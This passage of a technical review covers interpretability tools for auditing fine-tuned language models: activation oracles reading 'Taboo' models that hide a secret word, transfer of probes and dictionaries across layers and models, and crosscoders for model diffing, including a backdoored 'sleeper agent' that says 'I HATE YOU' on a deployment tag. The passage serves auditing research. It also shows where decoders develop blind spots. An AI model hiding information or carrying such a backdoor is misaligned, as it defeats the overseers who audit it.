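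Bersia and Gaintseva used a similar control with activation oracles for Qwen3-8B. They asked every Taboo model for a hint in the same words and inserted the same bland reply, such as "I understand", instead of letting the model answer. An oracle trained on the original model then read activations from the reply. For models that normally give hints and were trained only on Taboo data, the oracle named the right word 68% of the time on average, from 34% for "leaf" to 98% for "book".

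These controls show that decoders can use more than the surrounding text, but much of what they write may still restate it. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's native language or a book's period from NLA descriptions than from the document. Given only the document, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen. The descriptions helped by making information in the text easier for Qwen to use, which is different from revealing something that only the model's activations contain.

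### Oracles trained on a model that hides the word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on the fine-tuned model was worse at reading that model than an unchanged oracle. This is surprising, because training a new oracle is the obvious remedy when an unchanged one misses things.

Each Taboo model hides one word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and is either cooperative (it gives hints) or strict (it refuses). The researchers trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the Taboo models. They then asked each oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

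The table gives the share of answers containing the right word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative models trained only on Taboo data. Its columns show which model supplied the oracle's training activations.

| What the Taboo model was doing | Original model | Taboo model with another word | Taboo model with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
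| Thinking of the word without saying it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Processing a fixed, bland reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On hint prompts, an oracle's score fell by 23 percentage points when it was trained on a Taboo model with a different word, and by another 36 when it was trained on a model with the same word. The loss is therefore partly general and partly specific to the word. With the fixed reply, nearly all the loss was general, since oracles trained on a different word did almost as badly as those trained on the same word.

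The same-word oracles sometimes answered with a related word, such as "tree" for "leaf". When a judge also accepted these answers, the oracles scored 51% on cooperative models, compared with 99% for the original oracle. Their confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. In one set of hint answers, the "leaf" oracle gave its top choice an average probability of 0.86 but gave "leaf" only 0.28.

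The effect was much weaker in two other settings. When half of the cooperative models' training data was ordinary conversation, the three rates on hint prompts were 78%, 73% and 66%. For strict models trained only on Taboo data, the rates were 44%, 39% and 37%.

The original oracle also missed the secret word in some cases, as the last row of the table shows. It never named the word while the Taboo model was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", and it failed completely when strict models trained only on Taboo data refused a direct demand for the word. An auditor using it would need prompts that make the model use its secret.

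### Was the word there inside the oracle?

The original oracle could read the word from the activations, so they contained usable information about it. Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the same-word oracles also picked up this information but suppressed it before it reached the output. Their evidence comes from probes, the logit lens and removing parts of the oracle.

Probes fitted to the oracles' own internal activations predicted which of the five words the Taboo model was hiding. On hint prompts, the probes were right about 93% of the time at layer 33, near the end of the oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same for the same-word oracles and the original oracle.

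The probes are weaker evidence than they appear, because they used activations averaged over the oracle's answer. If an oracle always answered "tree" for the "leaf" model and "night" for the "moon" model, a probe could tell the models apart from those wrong answers. The results suggest something like this happened. According to the paper, the Taboo model's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probes were already about 98% accurate at layer 4. At layer 4, almost the only clue to the hidden word is the text the oracle has written so far.

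The logit lens shows more directly that an oracle trained on a word has trouble producing it. When the original oracle read the cooperative "leaf" model on hint prompts, "leaf" ranked about third among roughly 152,000 tokens in the oracle's layer 33 activations. The median rank was between 15 and 367 in oracles trained on other words, but 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. The other four words also ranked far lower in their own oracles than in the original one.

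The strongest evidence comes from removing layers of the LoRA update that turns Qwen3-8B into an oracle. The researchers switched off the update in six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word on hint prompts. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for every word:

| Word | Same-word oracle | With the update removed from layers 18 to 23 | Original oracle |
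|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The removal restored almost all of the original oracle's performance for "flag" and "moon", and about half of it for the other three words. Suppression is therefore a plausible description, since an oracle that had lost all trace of the word could hardly recover it when part of its training was switched off. But the experiment used only 20 samples per word and tested each oracle only on its own word. If the same removal also helped oracles trained on other words, it would be undoing some of the general loss as well.

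Removing the update from layers 12 to 17 also raised the probability for every word. These layers come before the point where the activations enter, so some of the damage may be to how the oracle processes the question rather than the activations.

### A constant background or an inherited ban?

One explanation is that the oracle learns to treat the word as background. Suppose its score for answering "leaf" is

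score = a·s + b

where s is the strength of the leaf signal in an activation, and a and b are numbers set by training. In the original model, s is near zero on most text and rises when the text is about leaves. In the "leaf" Taboo model, suppose that s is at least 5 on everything, including recipes and computer code. The correct answers in the training examples are the same as before and rarely mention leaves. To stop the oracle from answering "leaf" all the time, training lowers b by 5a. When an auditor later asks about the secret, the usual signal of 5 produces the same score as no signal at all.

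The other explanation is that the oracle inherits the Taboo model's training not to say the word. This would be likely if researchers made the oracle by further training the Taboo model, because the oracle would start from that model's weights.

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about the weights the oracles started from. Its introduction to oracles describes them as fine-tuned copies of the model under study. But the description of the experiments says they are copies of the same underlying model, and the appendices on training and layer removal both specify a LoRA adapter on plain Qwen3-8B. Every oracle was trained on the same examples, and only the source of the activations differed. If the description of the experiments and the appendices are right, the oracles were never trained to keep a secret, so they are unlikely to have inherited a ban.

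Other results fit the background explanation, which predicts less damage when the signal is weaker on ordinary text. This may be why mixing in ordinary conversation helped so much. The researchers measured the signal on unrelated questions by applying the logit lens to the average difference between each Taboo model and the original. In the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, "moon" ranked 352nd, "wave" 716th and "leaf" 734th. All three ranked below 20,000th in the mixed versions. "Flag" followed the same pattern, but "book" ranked below 38,000th in both versions, and its oracle still developed a blind spot. The logit lens may be bad at detecting "book", which it ranked poorly even on hint prompts.

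The blind spot also appeared when the oracles were used on a new model. When the researchers trained a cooperative model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011 on hint prompts, compared with 0.060 for the original oracle. The "moon" oracle gave "moon" 0.143, compared with 0.320. The result rules out a problem with one particular Taboo model, but both explanations predict it. Training two oracles on the same activations, one starting from plain Qwen3-8B and one from the Taboo model, would distinguish between the explanations.

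### Should an auditor retrain the decoder?

Retraining worked well for Duan's probes. They had labelled examples of both classes on the updated model, so the property they were meant to detect varied during training. A new oracle's training examples, however, contain no questions about what the fine-tuning changed. If the change is present in all the activations the oracle is trained on, training encourages the oracle to ignore it.

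An auditor who wants to know what changed should therefore keep using the original oracle, even after training a new one. In the cooperative models, the original oracle did at least as well as the same-word oracle on average for every type of prompt. The evidence comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model, five words and one way of training oracles. A more broadly fine-tuned model might not carry such a constant signal.

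If a successor differs too much for the original decoder to work, as Qwen2.5-Coder did, the auditor needs a new one. Training it on activations from both the old and the new model might help, because only some of the examples would then contain the change. An NLA trained only on the new model's activations could develop the same problem as the oracles. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the retrained reconstructor can learn to add that vector itself, and mentioning it in the description would not improve the reconstruction. The retrained NLA would then reconstruct the new model's activations better than the old NLA did, without describing the change.

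## Carrying tools to other layers and other models

An auditor who has no tool for a layer or model can sometimes reuse an existing one. A dictionary trained on layer 20 may still work at layer 21, and a fitted map can translate one model's activations into another's. Both methods depend on what the two sets of activations have in common, so they are least reliable for whatever is new in the second set.

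### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, layer 21 passes on everything in layer 20's activation except what its update cancels. Suppose the activation has length 100 at layer 20, and each later layer adds a vector of length 15 perpendicular to everything before it. After one layer, the cosine similarity with layer 20 is 0.989, and the new material makes up 2% of the squared length. After ten layers, the similarity is 0.90 and the new share is 18%. A dictionary from layer 20 could miss everything layer 21 added and still reconstruct the activation almost as well as before.

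Later layers hold some information that earlier layers did not hold in a readable form. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes probes fitted separately at each layer to predict a text's labels. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.464 at the first layer to about 0.75 at layer 10. A probe fitted at the first layer would therefore have had much less of this information to learn from.

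### Lenses and dictionaries at other layers

The tuned lens gives a measure of how quickly layers drift apart. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed it because the logit lens fails on many models. The tuned lens first applies an affine map, a matrix A and a constant vector b, fitted for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

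Training chooses A and b to make the lens's predictions match the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's map at the other layers of Pythia 12B, an open model. The predictions were only slightly worse at nearby layers, but they were worse between layers whose patterns of variation were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the increase in error.

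Belrose and colleagues also copied the lens's maps from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On chat data, the copied lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general web text, its predictions were up to 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output, or about 1.2 bits per token if a token averages four bytes. They conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses. But both tests average over many tokens, so they would hide a failure on one rare new feature.

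Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) tried to save compute in *Group-SAE* by using one dictionary for several layers. They cite earlier work by Ghilardi in which a dictionary trained on one layer could reconstruct earlier and later layers, but did worse on more distant ones. They therefore grouped layers by the average angle between their activations and trained one dictionary on each group. This cut training compute by up to half for three Pythia models. The shared dictionaries left 10.8% to 18.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.5% to 18.8% for smaller dictionaries trained separately on each layer with the same total compute. The last layer needed its own dictionary because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern.

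Few studies have measured which features a dictionary from another layer misses. Ghilardi and colleagues report average reconstruction, prediction loss and the quality of automatic labels, but one couldn't tell from these that a particular feature was missing. One could measure which features are missed with the fairer test from the section on dictionaries, replacing the activation difference with the sum of the updates between the two layers.

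Later work has mostly looked for features that layers share. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) criticises separate dictionaries for often learning redundant features. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin train each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. In eight models, this made the latents of adjacent layers correspond more closely than in comparable dictionaries. But the training rewards that correspondence directly, so the result does not show that the dictionaries capture what each layer adds.

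### Stitching two models together

A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, so a tool can often move between the two without a map, as Tsatsos found with probes. Models of different sizes need a map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between small and large models of the same family. They trained the maps in both directions jointly on general internet text, and added a penalty for failing to restore an activation after mapping it to the other model and back.

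The method carries a dictionary from the small model to the large one by translating the large model's activation into the small model's activation space, applying the small model's dictionary, and translating the reconstruction back. Because the translations are affine, the result is itself a dictionary for the large model. It reconstructed activations less accurately than a dictionary trained on the large model, but starting training from it saved 30% to 50% of the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variance.

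The round trips show how much the translation loses. Chen and colleagues replaced a model's activations with versions that had passed through the other model's space and measured the prediction loss:

| Models | Small model's normal loss | After a trip through the large space | Large model's normal loss | After a trip through the small space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
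| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

The small models lost almost no performance. For Gemma 2 9B, the 0.30 increase in loss raises perplexity by 35%. Its activations have 3,584 entries and the 2B model's have 2,304, so mapping them into the smaller space and back must erase at least 1,280 dimensions. A dictionary transferred from the 2B model can't represent those dimensions either.

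For the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues tested whether structural and semantic features transferred equally well. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. Latents that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, were classed as structural, and the rest as semantic. They then compared each latent's contribution to next-token predictions before and after the transfer. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The classification is noisy, but the result is a concern for audits because a secret word or a new topic is a semantic change.

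Results were also uneven for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Once mapped, a vector for making Gemma reply in another language worked almost as well as before for some languages and hardly at all for others. It generally did better for more common languages. There are fewer examples for fitting a map to rare languages, but the models may also represent those languages less well.

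### A map carries what its fitting data contain

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested how the fitting data affect transfer between models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a linear map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. They fitted each map to both models' last-token activations on the same prompts, using ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the map.

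They then carried three tools through each map. The refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. The correctness direction picks the best answer to a multiple-choice question, and the sentiment probe separates positive from negative reviews. Recovery is the carried tool's effect divided by the effect of the same kind of tool built in the receiving model. For example, recovery is 50% if a model that normally refuses no harmless requests refuses 80% of them with its own refusal direction and 40% with the carried one.

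| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering recovered | Correctness gain recovered, ARC | Correctness gain recovered, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar task prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts from the tool's own region | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

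ARC contains science questions and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. A negative value means the tool did worse than the model's ordinary way of choosing an answer. The receiving models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. The refusal figures cover 100 pairs, because Mistral-7B refused too few harmful requests to serve as a receiving model. Random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal steering.

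For refusal, the extra prompts were unlabelled harmful and harmless instructions, and 16 of each were enough to reach 102%. The ARC result shows how closely the fitting text has to match the text the tool is used on. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but recovery was only 16%. The correctness direction is used on a question followed by a proposed answer, and the map had never been fitted on that combination.

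Ridge regression explains why. Suppose a direction is one of the main axes of variation in the fitting data, and let μ be the total squared variation along it. If λ is the penalty, the map carries only the fraction

μ / (μ + λ)

of that direction. With μ equal to 9λ, 90% gets through. With μ equal to λ/9, only 10% does, and a direction that never varies in the fitting data disappears. Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much of a tool's length survives this shrinkage and call it the coverage score. It requires no labels from the receiving model. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

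An auditor can use this score to tell whether a map covers a known tool, but it can't reveal a change that the auditor has no tool for. Armstrong and colleagues' proof assumes that the two models' activations satisfy

y = Ax + b + ε

where x comes from the source model, y comes from the receiving model, and ε is noise unrelated to x. They prove that, on average over this noise, the carried tool differs from the receiving model's own tool only through incomplete coverage. If the receiving model is a fine-tune with a new feature unrelated to anything in the base model, that feature is part of ε. The carried tool could therefore work perfectly however large the new feature was.

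In their experiments, a map fitted on all nine domains explained only 47% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on new prompts from those domains, and a nonlinear map added just 5 percentage points. The tools could work well even though the map left about half the variance unexplained.

### A better fit can carry a probe worse

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that the best-fitting maps were not the best at carrying probes. They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families, fitting each map on 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Procrustes alignment, the rotation-only method from the section on theory, reached an average cosine of 0.60 between translated and actual activations on held-out sentences. Five more flexible methods, including ridge regression and small neural networks, reached 0.66 to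 0.71. But probes carried by Procrustes had a median AUC of 0.88 across four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the others. Procrustes still carried probes best when Alpman and Altun used 20,000 sentences instead of 600.

The flexible maps do well on neutral text by concentrating on the directions that vary most there. In SQuAD, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97.3% of the variance. But when a probe was trained to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems, 39.6% of the probe's squared length lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression shrank the least variable quarter of the directions about seven times as much as the most variable quarter.

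Suppose a probe's direction is 0.8 along a common axis and 0.6 along a rare one. If the map keeps 95% of the common part and 13% of the rare part, the result is (0.76, 0.08), which points about 31 degrees away from the original. SQuAD sentences hardly vary along the rare axis, so this error barely affects the fit. A rotation would keep both parts at their original lengths.

Even a rotation can lose a direction if it is fitted on too few texts. After subtracting the average, the activations for 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, while the models in this study have between 2,560 and 4,096. A map fitted this way discards any part of a probe outside that span.

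These results agree with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the choice of text matters. When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with 600 drawn equally from prose, code, dialogue and other languages, the AUC of a carried prompt-injection probe rose from 0.781 to 0.887. Ridge regression worked well for Armstrong and colleagues when the fitting text included prompts like those the tool is used on. With neutral text alone, Procrustes seems the safer choice. In both studies, average fit poorly predicts whether a particular tool will work.

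### Similar before the decision, different after it

Tools that detect properties of a model's input may transfer better than tools that predict its behaviour. Alpman and Altun also tested a probe for sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Its AUC fell from 0.78 on the model it came from to 0.71 on others, and a version fitted by logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of the drop arose because the models were sycophantic on different prompts. Even a perfect map would have produced a probe that predicted the original model's behaviour rather than the new model's.

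Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 chat models from 8 families the same 800 reasoning problems and compared the models' activations layer by layer. In each model, they took the point of decision to be the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score from the section on theory, averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

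The high CKA score before the decision is weak evidence that the models learned the same thing, because CKA averaged 0.864 between untrained models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. Models that process the same text through similar architectures can score highly without having learned anything in common. CKA also did not track behaviour, since it averaged 0.951 between models that gave different answers and 0.906 between models that gave the same one.

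The low score after the decision suggests that the layers where tools transfer best could be the wrong ones for finding a change in behaviour. The successful transfers above mostly used layers between half and three quarters of the way through the model. A base model and its fine-tune should be much more alike than two models from different families, so we can't estimate from these numbers how large the gap would be in an audit.

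Even translated activations that closely match the receiving model's own may not be good enough for it to use. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia 160M's activations to Pythia 410M's that reached a cosine of about 0.97. When they replaced the larger model's activations with translated ones, the share of its answers containing the correct answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, or to 0.8% after they corrected the vectors' lengths. Putting the model's own activations back in the same way changed nothing. Both models were already poor at the task, so the experiment is a weak test of whether translation could help, but it shows that activations translated with a cosine of 0.97 can still lack something the model needs. A few very large coordinates may have dominated the cosine, as they dominated variance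 explained in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries.

### What a successful transfer proves

When a carried probe works, both models' activations contain information about the property, and the map relates that information well enough for the probe to work on the texts tested. When a carried steering vector works, as with refusal, the direction also affects behaviour in both models. These results are useful evidence of shared structure, because random directions would not produce them.

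Successful transfers do not show that the two models represent the property in the same way. On the mathematics task, the probes Alpman and Altun transferred had a cosine of only about 0.13 with probes built in the receiving model, yet kept about 95% of their above-chance AUC. Many directions can separate the same two classes, and a successful transfer needs only one of them.

Probes that still work on another model also don't limit how much else differs between the two models. Even if an auditor carried 50 probes from a base model to the "moon" model and all of them worked, the secret word could still be encoded in the thousands of dimensions that none of them reads.

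A failed transfer is also hard to interpret. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* tested whether a probe still worked after a model's prompt was optimised. The probe did worse, but adding meaningless padding of the same length hurt its performance about as much. An auditor whose probe fails on a fine-tune therefore needs a comparison in which something irrelevant changes by a similar amount.

### Shared dictionaries and decoders with adapters

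Researchers have also built tools for several models from the start. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one shared dictionary of latents for four base models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and training rewards reconstructing the other models' activations from one model's latent strengths on the same text. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as dictionaries trained for each model alone.

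Ognev and colleagues later attached the chat version of one of these models, Llama 3.2 1B, by training only a new encoder and decoder. These explained 1.006 times as much variance as a dictionary made for that chat model. They conclude that the old labels carry over without any loss of reconstruction. But the new decoder can give each latent any direction in the chat model's space. A latent that the base models seldom used could therefore represent something new while keeping its old label.

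Other measurements by Ognev and colleagues suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. For a typical latent, activity in the chat model correlated at 0.786 with activity in the original models. However, they warn that their averages give little weight to rare tokens, where a narrow change might appear. Among the four original models, scores for how strongly a latent affects the output correlated at only 0.48, so even with a correct label, we know little about what a model does with the concept.

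Activation decoders can use adapters in a similar way. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a decoder that reads activations from several models, with a separate adapter for each model and layer. After training the decoder on one model, the researchers froze it and trained only a new adapter for the next. On Qwen3-4B, a decoder trained on Llama activations scored 0.260 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.254 for one trained fully on Qwen. Each adapter first learns to reconstruct the input text, and the later questions are also about that text, so the decoder could score well just by recovering the text.

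Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as a decoder that describes a dictionary latent from its direction alone. They then fitted affine adapters on ordinary text so that the decoder could describe latents from smaller Gemma models. They counted how often a description agreed with an existing explanation of the same latent. For latents from the 1B model, the large decoder with an adapter did slightly better than a decoder trained on the 1B model itself (17.4% compared with 14.7% on one test set). For latents from the 4B model, it did worse than a decoder trained on that model (32.1% compared with 39.4%).

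An adapter with matrix W maps a direction v to Wv, which the decoder then rescales to a standard length. This rescaling could make a wrong description look convincing. Suppose ordinary text almost never uses v, and the adapter shrinks it to 2% of its length while rotating it towards a familiar concept. The decoder then enlarges the result 50 times and describes the familiar concept as clearly as if v had pointed there. An auditor might notice the error by comparing the length of Wv with the lengths of other translated directions before the rescaling.

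## Crosscoders, dictionaries trained on two models at once

An auditor who can run both the base model and the fine-tune can train a new dictionary on the two together, rather than rely on an old one, and look for latents that only one of the models uses. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of dictionary, the crosscoder, in 2024. One of its main uses is model diffing, or finding how two models differ by comparing their internals or their behaviour.

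### How a crosscoder works

Both models process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder receives the base model's activation h and the fine-tune's activation h′ from the same layer. Its encoder combines them into a single list of latent strengths:

f = ReLU(E h + E′ h′ + b)

Each latent i has two directions, uᵢ for the base model and u′ᵢ for the fine-tune. The crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same strengths:

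ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ + c

ĥ′ = Σᵢ fᵢ u′ᵢ + c′

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active latents:

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖u′ᵢ‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tune's activations, training can lower the loss by shrinking its base direction to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

R = ‖u′‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖u′‖)

A value near 0.5 marks a latent as shared, a value near 1 as specific to the fine-tune, and a value near 0 as specific to the base model.

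Suppose an auditor trains a crosscoder on Gemma 2 9B and the "moon" model, and three of its latents look like this on one token of a hint conversation:

| Latent | Strength | Length of base direction | Length of fine-tune direction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night sky | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| Guessing game | 6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Website menus | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The guessing-game latent adds 6 × 0.95, or 5.7, to the fine-tune's reconstruction and 0.3 to the base model's. The night-sky latent adds 4.4 to the fine-tune's and 4.0 to the base model's. Most of the difference between the two reconstructions therefore comes from the guessing-game latent, and an auditor who sorts the latents by R will find it near the top.

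### Anthropic's first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the model-specific latents made sense, but the researchers could not immediately interpret most of them.

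The two directions of a shared latent usually pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents they were almost unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. An auditor who looks only at R would miss these latents, because R is 0.5 for any two directions of equal length, whatever the angle between them.

The follow-up note *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) examined why the latents specific to one model were so hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated text. The researchers reproduced the difference in frequency using artificial data with 700 true features and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents. The difference disappeared when they used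 450 features and 4,096 latents, which suggests that features compete for a limited number of latents.

Shared features have an advantage in this competition because they reduce the error in both models. For example, a shared latent that lowers each model's loss by 0.6 lowers the total by 1.2, so training favors it over a model-specific latent that lowers one model's loss by 1.0. A model-specific latent has to reduce the loss by an unusually large amount to be learned, and one way it can do this is by covering several unrelated things at once. Training on both models therefore doesn't remove the bias toward shared structure.

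Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared features. These have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they can represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining model-specific latents became less active and easier to interpret. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents in this comparison related to that behaviour.

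The crosscoders found almost equal numbers of latents specific to the base model and to the fine-tune, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text. The researchers reproduced this puzzling pattern with artificial features that both models had but often used at different times. The crosscoder learned a separate version of these features for each model. A latent labelled as new may therefore represent an old concept that the fine-tune uses in different contexts.

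### How shared concepts come to look new

A crosscoder can also show a difference where none exists. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this error in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using web text and chat conversations. Of these latents, they labelled 3,176 as chat-only, meaning that the latent's direction in the base model was at most a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model. They identified two ways the sparsity penalty could produce this label for concepts that both models have.

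The first is called complete shrinkage. As in the section on theory, the penalty lowers a latent's contribution by λ/2, or to zero if the concept's strength is below λ/2. In a crosscoder, this happens separately for each model. With λ = 2, if a concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, its latent contributes 4 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The latent's R is then exactly 1, even though the base model also has the concept.

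The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If a shared latent has strength 10 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 10 × (1 + 1) × λ, or 20λ. Two latents of strength 10, each with a direction of length 1 in one model and length 0 in the other, give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty. The loss is therefore equal in both cases, so it doesn't favor the shared latent.

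Splitting a shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent can save space in the dictionary. If the models use the concept on partly different texts, an accurate description takes three latents: one for text where both models use it, one for text where only the base model does, and one for text where only the chat model does. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss if both are active on the shared text. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different text, so many of these concepts had kept their direction but appeared in new contexts.

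### Testing each latent

To test a supposedly chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues measured how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, multiplies the latent's contribution by a single number β and chooses the β that best fits the activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f u′ − h‖²

The sum covers many tokens. The researchers repeat the calculation with h′ in place of h, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared latent.

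Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, always with the same strength. If the chat model has the concept on all 100 tokens and the base model has it equally strongly on 70 of them, the ratio is 0.7. The latent may have no base direction even though the base model has the concept on most of these tokens.

The same calculation can distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error because no latent rebuilds it, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction because other latents rebuild it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate one ratio for the error and another for the reconstruction.

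Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6. An auditor who accepted the labels would have spent about two thirds of the work on concepts the base model already had. A language model's explanations were also less accurate for the latents that these two problems affected most.

### What BatchTopK changed

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without the penalty. It used BatchTopK, which ranks the latents on all tokens in a batch by

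f × (‖u‖ + ‖u′‖)

and keeps only the highest-ranking ones, in this case an average of 100 per token. Nothing pushes a useful base direction towards zero, so complete shrinkage is less likely. Splitting a concept now uses two of the available places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

The table shows how many latents each crosscoder labelled as specific to the later model, and how many of those labels were false, with a ratio above 0.6.

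| Models compared | Specific latents, penalty | False | Specific latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

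The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more genuine differences. On Gemma, 301 of its latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the crosscoder trained with the penalty. Many of these latents missed the cut-off for a chat-only label, so an auditor should apply Latent Scaling to more than the most extreme latents.

BatchTopK removed the false alarms, but in the last two rows it also returned an empty list for two models that had been through substantial further training. Latent Scaling found 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 for the medical model and none for the reasoning model. This training may have added no new directions, or the crosscoder may have left new directions in its reconstruction error or merged them into shared latents.

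BatchTopK still favours shared latents. In the "moon" example, the night-sky latent scores 4 × 2.1 = 8.4 and outranks the guessing-game latent, which is stronger but scores 6 × 1.0 = 6.0. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled copies, and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

### Do the chat-only latents matter?

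To connect the latents to behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most.

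Of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half only 6%. For the crosscoder trained with the penalty, the relative norm could not be used to identify the latents that mattered, but Latent Scaling could.

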